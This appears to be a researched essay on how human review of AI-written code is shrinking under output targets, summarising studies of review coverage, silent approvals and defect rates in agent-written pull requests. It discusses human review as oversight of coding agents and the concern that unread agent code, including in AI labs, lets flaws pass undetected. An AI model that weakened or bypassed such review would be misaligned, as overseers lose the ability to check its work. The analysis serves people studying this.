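# Reducing human review of AI-generated code under cost pressure

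## What does code review do, and what is feared when it is cut?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it becomes part of the product. Software companies and open-source projects have relied on it for decades, and it has always taken skilled people's time. When people also wrote the code, review time rose roughly in step with the amount of code. That link has weakened with coding agents, AI systems that take an instruction in ordinary language and then write, run and revise code on their own. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code.

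When AI agents write code faster than staff can read it, an organisation can slow the agents down, pay for more human review, or let code through unread. The last option is the cheapest in the short run, but critics fear damage that stays hidden until something serious breaks. Defenders answer that software can now do much of the checking.

### One change, from request to running system

In a hypothetical case, an online shop loses sales because its payment provider is sometimes slow to respond, so an engineer asks a coding agent to make the checkout retry whenever a payment request times out. The agent edits forty lines, writes tests for them and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to be checked before anyone merges it into the main code.

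The change contains a defect. A time-out may mean that the request never reached the provider, or that the provider charged the card but its reply got lost. In the second case, the new code charges the customer twice.

The first check is automated tests, which run the code and compare the result with an expected one. They catch crashes, wrong totals and old features that the change broke, if somebody thought to test for them. The agent's own test simulates a provider that fails once and then succeeds, and it passes because the order goes through. A test that simulated a lost reply would have failed, but the agent wrote its tests from the same understanding of time-outs that produced the defect.

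The next step is automated review, in which software, today usually an AI model, examines the pull request. The model can notice a problem in the code even if nobody thought of the situation that causes it. Double charging is a well-known hazard of repeated payment requests, so the model might well flag it here. But it cannot use facts that are not recorded anywhere it can look. Whether this provider discards duplicate requests may be written only in a contract, or known only to the engineer who refunded customers after a similar mistake last year.

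In human review, a person other than the author examines the pull request before it is merged. The engineer who handled the refunds would probably ask what happens if the first charge went through. A colleague with a dozen other pull requests waiting may see tidy code and passing tests, and approve. An approval with no written comment is a silent approval, while a substantive review includes at least one comment written by a person. The record of a silent approval doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code carefully or didn't read it at all.

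When an agent writes the code, it is less clear who counts as the author. Much more agent code has had a human review if the engineer who gave the instruction counts as a reviewer than if that engineer counts as the author. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that this choice alone determines whether agents' pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub get more or less independent review than people's do.

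The merge is often automatic. In Gerrit, a widely used review tool, a team can require a positive score from a reviewer and another from a verifier, which may be a person or a program that runs the tests. Gerrit then merges the change once it has both scores. Deployment puts the merged code on the machines that serve customers. Monitoring software checks for crashes, slow pages and failed payments, and in the shop's case failed payments go down, so the change looks like a success. The double charge is now a latent defect, a fault in the running system that has not yet caused a visible failure. When complaints arrive, somebody may merge a revert, a change that undoes the earlier one. Researchers often count reverts as a rough sign of defects, but a revert can come weeks late, and the count misses faults that a team patches instead.

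### What reviewers get from it

Formal review began partly as a way to save money. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described an IBM procedure in which a moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester went through five steps: an overview, private preparation, an inspection meeting, rework of the errors, and a follow-up. In the meeting, the coder usually paraphrased every piece of logic while the others looked for errors. They covered about 150 lines of code an hour and met for no more than two hours at a time. A full inspection of systems code took four people about 90 to 100 person-hours.

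Fagan thought inspections were worthwhile because an error cost 10 to 100 times as much to fix late in a project as early. At the insurer Aetna, inspections caught 82% of all the errors found in one business program by six months after release, and the project took 46.5 programmer-days where an estimating program had predicted 62. These results come from a single program by two programmers, and the size of the saving depends on how accurate the forecast was. Fagan also warned that unless managers scheduled inspections like any other work, immediate pressure would push them aside, which would bring short-term relief but make the project longer and more expensive.

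According to the programmer Kent Beck, in *Party of One for Code Review!*, hardly anyone followed the full procedure, because it was too tedious. What spread was the habit of asking a colleague to look at a change before the merge. Open source strengthened the case for it, since maintainers often did not know the person who had sent them code. Beck admits to having approved pull requests without the time to understand them, well before AI entered the picture. (A vendor of AI review sponsors Beck's newsletter, which matters more for his remarks on tools than for this history.)

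*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013) is the best-known study of what the lighter kind of review yields. At Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird observed and interviewed 17 developers, sorted 570 review comments by hand, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. The study covered only code written by people. Finding defects was the most common main reason for review, chosen by 44% of managers and the same share of programmers. Yet only 14% of the comments dealt with defects. Of those 78 comments, 65 concerned logical slips such as a wrong condition, and five concerned security. Improvements to style, readability and unused code made up 29% of all comments, and the next largest group was questions and answers about the purpose of the change.

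Bacchelli and Bird sampled comments only from discussion threads with at least two comments, which excluded an important kind of review, the silent approval. Counting comments also gives a prevented double charge the same weight as a complaint about a variable name. Still, the interviews were consistent with the counts. Developers described colleagues who corrected formatting but missed security problems, and 82% of the surveyed programmers said that reviewers who already know the files give different feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed. A reviewer who knows the files may find a defect like the shop's, but one who is new to the code probably will not.

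Code review was also meant to spread knowledge. All but one of the interviewees brought up learning without being asked, and one manager wanted review to groom "backup developers" for parts of the system that only one or two people understood. Only 8% of programmers put spreading knowledge first, and only 12 of the 570 comments explicitly passed on knowledge. But a reviewer can learn a lot from a change without writing a comment, so comment counts probably understate this benefit badly.

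Review also assigns responsibility. Managers at Microsoft wanted to be sure that nobody could secretly alter the product, and an approval puts a second name beside the author's. When an agent writes the code, approval matters more because the engineer who gave the instruction may never have read the result. If so, only the reviewer can answer for it. An AI reviewer would serve neither of these purposes, even if it found every defect a colleague would have found.

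### Does more review mean fewer defects?

McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, tried to measure how code review affects software quality. They started with five open-source projects but dropped Android and LibreOffice because they could link only 2% and 14% of changes to a review. That left Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and two imaging toolkits, VTK and ITK, all again written by people. They counted the defects that developers fixed in each component (a directory of files) in the six months after a release. They fitted regression models that controlled for size, complexity, earlier defects, the amount of recent change and the number of authors.

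They looked first at review coverage, the share of changes that receive a review. Higher coverage was associated with fewer defects, but it added significant explanatory power in only two of the four releases. In Qt 5.0.0, the model predicted at least one defect in a typical component once coverage fell below 60%. But 87% of the defective components in that release had full coverage, nearly the same as the share among all its components, about 90%.

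Participation was more consistently linked to defects. Among components with full coverage, those with a larger share of undiscussed changes had more defects in all three releases that McIntosh and colleagues could test. Their measure ignores bot comments, so it roughly counts changes approved without human comment. Where more than 71% of changes were undiscussed, the model predicted at least two defects in both Qt releases. In Qt 5.0.0, it predicted five additional defects where authors alone had approved at least 84% of changes. These predictions are for a hypothetical component with median values on all other measures, and the method rounds fractions of a defect up. A journal version, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015), added reviewers' expertise and found that it was also significantly linked to defects.

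A replication makes it hard to treat this work as proof that thin review causes defects, as readers often do. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, reanalysed the original Qt data and added data from Google's Chrome browser. The influence of the review measures varied from release to release and depended on which of several overlapping variables the analyst kept. For Qt 5.0, the model explained 62% of the variation in defects with the review measures and 61% without them. Earlier defects, size and authorship accounted for most of the model's explanatory power. Krutauz and colleagues then mapped how the variables depend on one another and found no direct path from review to later defects. Undiscussed changes tended to be in files that already had problems.

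I would not read the replication as evidence that review is useless, and neither do its figures require it.

Qt's developers reviewed 10,003 of the 10,163 changes behind release 5.0.0, and Google requires a review of every change to Chrome. Comparing closely reviewed code with slightly less closely reviewed code in such projects cannot show what happens when an organisation stops reviewing code.

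It is also unclear how much of this applies to code written by agents. The reviewers at Microsoft found it hardest to understand why a change had been made, and they often asked the author in person. With agent code there may be no one to ask, which would make review harder and perhaps more necessary. But agents may make fewer of the small logical errors that reviewers mostly catch, which would make review less valuable.

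### The feared sequence

The case against cutting review is a chain of five claims. Each needs its own evidence.

1. Organisations cut review. Either coverage has to fall, or it has to hold steady while silent approvals replace substantive reviews. Fewer comments alone would prove little, since simple changes need fewer.

2. Quality slips unseen. More defects per comparable change have to reach customers while the measures that managers watch stay calm. This is awkward to test, because a decline that shows up in the ordinary figures is not unseen. The evidence has to come from slower work, such as audits or defects that somebody traces back to their origin months later.

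3. Engineers lose their grasp of the system. Comprehension debt, the gap between the code an organisation runs and the code its people understand, has to grow, and engineers have to become worse at explaining or repairing their own system without AI help. Agarwal and colleagues propose a loop here: a heavier load makes reviews shallower, shallow reviews build less understanding, and people who understand less review less well. They derived it from a sample of 3,100 blog posts and forum threads, and they present it as a theory that nobody has yet tested.

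4. Managers who cannot read the code do not act on warnings. Somebody has to have described the technical risk (the probability and cost of failures caused by how a system is built or changed) to a person with power over the budget, before the failure. That person has to have done nothing because they could not judge the warning. A manager who understood the risk and accepted it is a different case. Quiet months make inaction easier, through what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called normalisation of deviance: people come to accept an unsafe practice because it has not yet caused a disaster.

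5. A failure finally shows the damage. An investigation has to lead back to a change that a competent reader would have had a fair chance of stopping. An outage at a company that uses coding agents is not enough, because software companies had outages before. The damage might also never announce itself, and simply make every later change slower and dearer.

This sequence can stop at any step. If automated checks catch the flaws that human reviewers used to catch, review can shrink without a loss of quality, and engineers who still understand their system can fix many of the flaws that get through. Bodkin and colleagues fear the sequence most in AI laboratories, where a flaw in research code can pass into a trained model and may then be expensive to remove or impossible to detect. They consider approval meaningless when the reviewer does not understand the code.

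A company can deliberately reduce human review by changing its merge rules so that certain pull requests need no human approval. Under risk-tiered review, for instance, people must read changes that could do serious harm, while other changes need only pass automated checks. Someone is responsible for such a decision, and because its date is known, the company can compare defects before and after it.

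Review can also become less thorough while everyone still follows the rules. As agents produce more, review load (the number of pull requests each reviewer has to handle in a period) rises, and people respond by reading faster. One practitioner in Agarwal and colleagues' collection said, "They're skimming, not reading". Coverage may stay at 100% throughout, so a manager who watches only that figure will miss the decline.

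Cost pressure can produce either result, and the two are not always easy to tell apart. A firm that gives every engineer an agent and freezes hiring leaves less time to read each change, even if nobody discussed review when setting the budget.

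## How much AI-written code do people still review?

The figure of 75% or more for AI-written code at the leading AI companies comes from three statements that Bodkin and colleagues collected. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said 80% in an interview. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. These are the companies' own figures, and they may not measure the same thing. A line that an engineer accepted from autocomplete and a change that an agent made alone could both count as written by AI.

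None of the three figures shows how much of the code a person read. Pichai's comes closest, but an engineer can approve code without reading it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement on AI risk, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A pseudonymous colleague known as roon posted that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's agent Claude Code, published a ladder of AI adoption in July 2026 and placed his company on the third step, where automated review and controls on agents' inputs protect the code and people step in only in exceptional cases. These three people may not be typical of their employers. Measuring review requires records of who reviewed what, which are available for one software company and thousands of open-source projects.

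### One company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of a single company. It covers a mid-sized firm that sells customer-support software to businesses and has several hundred people in research and development. The firm shared its internal records on condition of anonymity and took no part in the analysis. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The firm paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use.

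The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, excluding those opened by bots. The share of pull requests that the firm attributed to AI rose from almost zero to about 90%.

Output did double, but it took ten months, and there was little change when the email was sent. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. It is harder to tell how much of this increase the tools caused, because the developers who adopted AI first were already more productive than the rest. The study therefore compared each developer's output with that same developer's earlier months, then subtracted the change over the same period among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed (a difference-in-differences design). In the preferred estimate, output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with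 use, reaching 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Other versions of the model put the average effect of adoption between about 14% and 42%, and the results from the two most cautious versions are not statistically significant by the usual standard.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. This suggests that the extra pull requests added code to review, and that developers did not meet such a target just by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. If they had, a lower rate of review per pull request would mean little.

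The volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of developers reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, which left too few people to read the code. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%, passing the share reviewed by humans within months of the mandate. Substantive reviews fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while silent approvals stayed at roughly half.

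### The same figures as counts

Percentages hide how much the total grew. Suppose the firm had 100 pull requests at the start, and so 310 at the end.

| Human review received | At the start | At the end | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| Substantive review | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

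The number of pull requests that no second person reviewed grew about ninefold. This figure is approximate because the growth in volume is measured from January to April 2025, while He and colleagues give no date for the 89% from which coverage fell. So few pull requests went unreviewed at first that changing the starting coverage by a few percentage points changes the estimate a lot. If coverage in early 2025 was 85%, the number of unreviewed pull requests grew less than sevenfold, and if it was 92%, more than twelvefold. The starting point for substantive review is also uncertain. The share of merged pull requests that received substantive review peaked at about 48% before the mandate, and from that level the number of substantive reviews would have risen by about a third rather than two-thirds.

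On any of these baselines, far more code went in without a second reader, but people also did more substantive reviewing than before. The 65 substantive reviews in the table were spread over 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each person did about as many as when the total was 39. This fits the paper's finding that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while that reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled. So the first step of the feared sequence happened here only in a relative sense. People don't seem to have cut back on careful reviewing, which grew about as fast as the number of reviewers, but the amount of code grew twice as fast.

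He and colleagues say that the review load doubled, which follows from dividing all pull requests by the number of reviewers. But by the end about a third of pull requests reached no reviewer, so the firm relieved its reviewers partly by letting some code skip review. Counting only the pull requests that reached a reviewer, the load per reviewer rose by a factor of about 1.6. This figure is rough because several people may review the same change.

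The waiting times are consistent with this. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a substantive review took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell, as fewer went through human review. Late in the period, the firm began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, with no person involved.

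Reviewers do not seem to have let agents' code through more easily than their colleagues' code. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and found that those with the AI label were as likely as the others to get a human review. The labelled ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed probably fell for both kinds alike, although by the end there were few unlabelled ones left to compare.

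These figures come from one firm with unlimited tools and a public target, and He and colleagues regard its productivity gains as an upper bound for the industry. The firm may also be an extreme case for review, because few firms have tripled their volume of pull requests in a year. The figures also don't measure how risky the unreviewed changes were. Reverts did not become more common, but they are only a rough sign of quality.

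### Open-source projects

On GitHub, human review of agents' code has instead become more common, at least on one measure. Agarwal and colleagues sampled 3,000 public projects from 16,317 that had both agents' and people's pull requests in 2025, and retrieved 2,860 of them. They sorted more than 2.5 million pull requests using traces that coding agents leave, such as account and branch names. In mid-2025, over 50% of agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 this had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for people's pull requests. The share of projects that merged every agent pull request unreviewed fell from 34% to 13%.

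The median time to merge agents' code also rose, from about 20 minutes to two or three hours, compared with about eight hours for people's code by the end. Agarwal and colleagues take this to mean that maintainers were at first willing to merge agents' work unchecked and then began to treat it like anyone else's. That is plausible, but the mix of users may also have changed. If the earliest adopters were mostly developers working alone, with no one to ask for a review, review coverage would rise as larger teams started using agents, even if nobody changed their habits.

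Maintainers also seem to have been selective about what they merged without review. Among projects that merged some pull requests unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests had no human review, compared with 41% of their refactorings (changes to the structure of code meant to preserve its behaviour) and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's pull requests, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. This resembles an informal version of risk-tiered review, but it is not obviously safe, as the agent's misleading test in the checkout example shows.

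Review looks much rarer in another set of projects. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) looked at pull requests in popular repositories and compared those that people wrote alone with those that people submitted from their own accounts with an agent's help. Among merged pull requests, 79.0% of those written with an agent had no comment or review from anyone but the submitter, compared with 19.8% of those written alone.

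Newcomers who used agents got surprisingly little outside review. Gao and colleagues used each file's history to identify who had written code in the project before agents arrived. Among people with no such code, 87% of the merged pull requests written with an agent had no outside human feedback, compared with 61% for the half of existing contributors who owned the most code. These newcomers' changes were merged in an average of 0.18 days, or a little over four hours, while newcomers who worked without AI waited 3.68 days and got more comments than established contributors did. Gao and colleagues suggest that the agents took on easy tasks, but they did not test this. Some of the apparent newcomers may also have been maintainers using a second account, since the study did not match accounts belonging to the same person.

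The two GitHub studies conflict less than they seem to. Gao and colleagues' data include mid-2025, when Agarwal and colleagues also found that most agent pull requests had no human review. The Gao study was too early to capture the later improvement, but dates explain only part of the difference.

Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first three months of 2024, when they detected no use of coding agents, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a pull request as reviewed only if a person other than its author filed a formal review within eight weeks. Among pull requests without detected AI use, about 77% were reviewed in early 2024 and 79% in June 2026. Among those with detected AI use, 71% were reviewed in June 2026. The typical monthly gap between the two groups was about eight percentage points.

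Bodkin and colleagues separated out 42 "fleet operators", accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026, while the accounts' share of all merged pull requests grew from about 5% to 15%. Review coverage across all accounts fell from 76% to 68%, but it stayed at 77% when fleet operators were excluded, so they account for the whole decline. The researchers chose these accounts by volume alone, so agents did not necessarily write their code. Individual projects also did not necessarily review less than before. In repositories active throughout the study, people still reviewed 44% of fleet operators' pull requests in June 2026.

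Review coverage held up elsewhere, but reviewers left fewer comments per line changed. In early 2024, they left about 4 comments on specific lines for every thousand lines changed. By June 2026, that rate had fallen to 46% of its early 2024 level for pull requests without detected AI use and to 36% for those with it. Bodkin and colleagues cautiously interpret the decline as a sign that reviewers were paying less attention.

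The drop looks smaller when measured per pull request. According to their monthly figures, the average reviewed pull request without detected AI use grew from about 370 changed lines to about 600, while comments on each one fell by roughly a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.10. Pull requests with detected AI use got almost the same number, about 1.11. Reviewers may therefore be giving each pull request only slightly less attention. Some of the added lines may not need reading, because the count includes files that a program generated and libraries that a developer copied in. Attention to code that does need reading has probably fallen by between a quarter and a half, though nobody has measured it directly.

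The 79% is also not a reliable rate for code that people wrote, because the group without detected AI use must include a good deal of AI-written code. Only 17% of the pull requests had traceable AI use at the end of the study, and Bodkin and colleagues call this a floor. Several tools leave no trace, and some projects' merging habits erase the traces of others. The undetected AI-written code might partly explain why comment rates in the two groups converged.

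### How counting rules reverse the result

Agarwal and colleagues recorded who took part in the discussion of each pull request, so their data can be used to calculate how much the results depend on whether the engineer who invoked an agent counts as a reviewer. The shares below are averages across projects over the whole period.

| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
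|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agents' pull requests get independent human review more often than people's depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the person who invoked it counts as an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agents' pull requests had an independent human review, compared with 48.0% of people's. If the person who invoked the agent is the author, the figure for agents' pull requests falls to 25.4%, about half the rate for people's.

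Agarwal and colleagues found that only about 12% of agents' pull requests went unreviewed, but they counted a pull request as reviewed even if its author was the only person in the discussion. Coverage is much lower for both groups under a stricter definition that requires a second person. They found that independent review of agents' code grew only modestly. Most of the overall improvement in coverage came from people looking at the output of their own agents.

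The type of account has the same effect in Gao and colleagues' data. When a pull request came from a person's account, that person's reading did not count as outside feedback, and 79.0% of the merged pull requests from these accounts had no outside feedback. When the agent had its own bot account, any human counted as an outsider, including the person who started the agent, and only 1.3% of those pull requests closed without human feedback. An engineer who asks for a change, reads the result and merges it could end up in either group, depending on the tool used.

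The stricter definition suits the purposes of review better, because an engineer who misunderstood how time-outs work when writing the instruction will probably still misunderstand it when reading the result. But it understates how much of agents' code people check, because it doesn't count that engineer's reading as review.

A fairer comparison might count how many people have read the code. A change that a person wrote and nobody reviewed has one reader, its author. An agent's change that only its invoker examined also has one. When nobody reviews an agent's change, it may have no reader at all, and a third of agents' pull requests in the average project were in this position. (The invoker may of course have read some of them without leaving a comment.)

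By this standard, the change at the firm that He and colleagues studied could be worse than it looks from the coverage figures. The researchers treated the engineer as the author both before and after AI arrived. In early 2025, unreviewed pull requests were usually written by someone who knew what was in them. By April 2026, agents usually wrote them, and the records don't show whether the engineers read them before submitting them.

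The choice of average can reverse a result as well. If one project merges 900 agent pull requests and reviews half of them, while nine small projects merge ten each and review them all, 55% of all the pull requests are reviewed, but the average project reviews 95%. In the data of Bodkin and colleagues, the eight-point gap in review rates between pull requests with and without detected AI use disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors. With that weighting, both rates were 78% in June 2026. The gap comes from projects that merge a lot of AI-written code relative to the number of people who work on them.

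Agarwal and colleagues found that, with all projects pooled, 12% of agents' code and 14% of people's code went unreviewed in February 2026. But averaged across projects over the whole period, the rates were 34.5% for agents and 30.5% for people. The median project merged almost no code without review in any month, whether agents or people wrote it.

An average across projects shows how a typical team behaves, and typical open-source teams seem to review agents' code about as often as other code. The pooled figure is better for estimating how much unread code is in use, because a defect can do harm even if the project that merged it is atypical. The pooled figures are mostly more worrying, apart from the recent GitHub trend.

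Researchers also disagree about the direction of the trend. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their results with those of Yu and colleagues, who followed individual reviewers over time and found that they approved more of agents' code and commented less on it. Both could be right. More projects may now ask for a review, which would raise the share of code that gets reviewed, while each reviewer becomes less careful.

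### Why people read less

The simplest explanation is that reviewers have limited time. One practitioner quoted by Agarwal and colleagues wrote, "Reviewer throughput grows linearly with headcount", while AI multiplies what each developer can produce. This fits well with the mandate study, in which the firm's median reviewer did about three reviews with comments a month both before and after the mandate.

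Review may come under strain before output triples. In *Scaling Code Reviews*, Appajodu and Boyapati, two engineering leaders at the software company Salesforce, reported that code volume there rose by about 30% and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 changed lines. Overall review time rose each quarter, but the time spent on the largest pull requests levelled off or fell. Appajodu and Boyapati took this to mean that reviewers had stopped engaging properly with those pull requests. They think people approve after a superficial look once a thorough review takes more effort than it seems to be worth.

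Appajodu and Boyapati wrote their article to present a review tool that Salesforce had built, so it helped them to describe a problem that justified the tool. They also give no figures for review times. Still, they were admitting to a weakness in their own company's safeguards, which firms seldom do without a reason.

Besides lacking time, reviewers seem to find agents' code harder to read critically. Practitioners reported approving code faster because it looked professional, and having to work out what code was for when no person had decided its purpose. Some also found this reviewing draining. Agarwal and colleagues treat these as hypotheses drawn from online posts, where vocal early adopters are over-represented. If the hypotheses are right, hiring reviewers in proportion to output would not fully restore the old level of scrutiny.

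Managers add to the pressure when they reward output. According to press reports cited by He and colleagues, the online-shop platform Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. Shopify staff also had to prove AI could not do a job before asking for more headcount, according to the headline of CNBC's April 2025 report. A rule like that could have the same effect on review as a hiring freeze, though neither report is evidence that it did.

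The choice of target also matters. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, a merged pull request counted towards the target whether or not anyone had read it. A careful review that delayed a merge into the next month made the current month look worse. The headline number also did not reflect the fall in review coverage. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for review coverage and depth alongside any output target, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review.

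None of these studies documents staff cuts made to save money, which would be the most direct link between cost pressure and reading less code. He and colleagues report that Coinbase dismissed people for refusing to use AI. At their own firm, the number of reviewers grew by half. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 a month per active developer between July 2025 and April 2026, so the firm was hardly economising. It paid for much more code but did not increase its spending on review to match.

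None of the five works records an organisation deciding to drop human review to save money. The closest cases are the automatic approvals at that same firm and the management by exception that Cherny described at Anthropic. Both deliberately let code be merged without a human reading it, but evidently to keep up with the agents. Salesforce chose to keep its human reviewers and give them better tools.

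Cost-driven decisions could be common without appearing in these studies. He and colleagues had logs of pull requests and tool use, which would not contain budget discussions. The GitHub studies relied on public records of code and comments, and a company that dropped review to save money would have little reason to announce it.

Many projects may never have decided how much AI-written code to review. Gao and colleagues searched contribution guides and similar documents in 145 projects and found rules on using coding agents in only 19. They had picked the 145 projects because their documents contained the name of an agent or a related word, so the share among all projects is probably lower. Most of the rules asked contributors to disclose their use of AI. Of the 15 projects that had guidance before their first AI-assisted pull request, only one updated any of the documents afterwards, and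 that update did not change the guidance.

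## Does quality fall when people read less of the code?

At the firm with the doubling target, the number of unreviewed pull requests grew about ninefold, yet reverts did not become more common. Reviewers might have caught few defects in those pull requests, or reverts may be a poor measure of the defects that got through. Whether AI-written code has more defects than human-written code is a separate question from whether the same code reaches customers with more defects when nobody reviews it.

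Whether agents write worse code than people is a separate question from whether quality falls when people review less of it. Agents might write cleaner code than people do, and a reviewer might still catch a serious fault in one change out of fifty. Or agents' code might be worse in ways that reviewers rarely notice, in which case dropping review would let few additional faults through. Nearly all the published studies compare agents' code with people's, and agents' code often got less review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded human review for 61% of agents' pull requests in popular open-source projects. A difference in defects can therefore come from the author, the lack of review, or both.

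### Is AI-written code more defective?

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) provides the most direct count of how often merged pull requests were later repaired. It covers open-source projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity), and the agents' pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025. The study first identified bug fixes that were merged within 30 days and touched one of the same files. Two of the researchers then labelled a sample by hand, and an AI model judged the rest, keeping only fixes for problems the original change had introduced. A bug fix in the same file followed 22.9% of the agents' pull requests, but only 4.5% were followed by a fix for a problem they had introduced.

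Over the months covered for both groups, 3.7% of 2,012 agent pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of 4,063 from people. Within the same repositories, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The difference in rates is a little over one pull request in a hundred, and the models are now more than a year old. The difference may also be due more to a lack of review than to the code, since agents' pull requests often went unreviewed at the time. About 70% of the fixes came from the same agent that had made the change, so some developers may have merged early and then had the agent correct its work.

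Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, covered a later period, May 2025 to May 2026. They followed every line added to 182 active open-source projects until a later commit (a recorded set of edits) altered or removed it. Agents' lines were about as likely to change as people's, but corrective commits, meaning bug fixes, security fixes and reverts, changed agents' lines at a 49% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Scanning tools also found 14% more security warnings per line in agents' code, and the rate of serious warnings was 51% higher. These are averages over a year in which the models improved a good deal, so the gap may have narrowed during that time.

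The result on corrective commits may depend on how researchers decide what counts as a bug fix. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) repeated several published analyses on their own data, 854,139 lines from 2,802 pull requests in 215 projects. They also compared methods of sorting commits by purpose against human labels. Keyword rules scored 0.38 and AI models about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In their data, the higher corrective rate depended on which method they used. Xia and Miller relied mainly on rules, with an AI model for unclear cases, but they also checked 100 of their labels by hand and reported agreement of 0.94. The rerun used different data, so it does not prove that their labels were wrong, but it does make the 49% less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

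### Churn

A popular argument that AI-written code is worse relies on churn, the share of new code that somebody soon changes or removes. The analytics company GitClear examined 153 million changed lines and projected that churn within two weeks would double by 2024, according to Farrag's (2026) literature review, *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*. But GitClear did not know which lines came from AI. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that it compared the periods before and after GitHub's Copilot assistant, so anything else that changed in those years could have contributed.

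Studies that can identify agents' code disagree on whether it is changed more often than people's code. Popescu and colleagues, as summarised by Rahman and colleagues, checked new lines after three days, one week and three weeks. People's commits kept all their lines more often than commits from any of five agents, though the differences were small. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and Shihab (2026) found instead that later changes touched agents' code less often than people's.

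To find out why, Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of the analysis, varying nine choices such as whether to count lines or whole pull requests. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than people's code whichever choices they made. For Devin, an agent designed to work alone, the result depended on these choices. When they treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 versions that compared code across projects found that Devin's code changed sooner than people's. But one commit often rewrites hundreds of lines. After they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only three versions still found a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. No version that compared code within the same project found a difference.

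Churn would be a weak guide to defects even if everyone measured it the same way. In the hypothetical shop, the lines that charge customers twice would count as durable code until somebody traced the complaints to them. A developer who improves a sound function the day after merging it adds to churn. People may also leave code alone because they don't understand it well enough to risk changing it.

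### Is it harder to maintain?

Code can work correctly and still be hard to change. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied this by comparing 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that did not, before and after each adoption. The study covers an early generation of tools, since most adoptions took place between August 2024 and March 2025 and Cursor's agent mode became the default only in February 2025.

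He, Miller and colleagues found that output in projects using Cursor jumped for about two months and then returned to its earlier level. Warnings from static analysis (software that checks code without running it) rose by 30% and stayed high. Complexity, a score of how hard the code is to follow, rose by about 42%. Much of both increases came from having more code. A second model accounted for how size, output and quality affected one another over time. In that model, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings, and its separate effect on complexity was about 9%. The researchers conclude that projects using Cursor may produce no more warnings than other projects growing at the same pace. They also found that rising complexity slowed later work.

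In a controlled experiment, *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) found no reliable evidence that AI-assisted code was easier or harder to extend. Developers completed a programming task in Java, some of them with an AI assistant, and other developers then extended the results without AI. Code from developers who used AI habitually scored slightly higher on an automated measure of code quality. The plan for the experiment appeared in August 2024 as *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?*, which leaves less room for choosing an analysis to suit the results.

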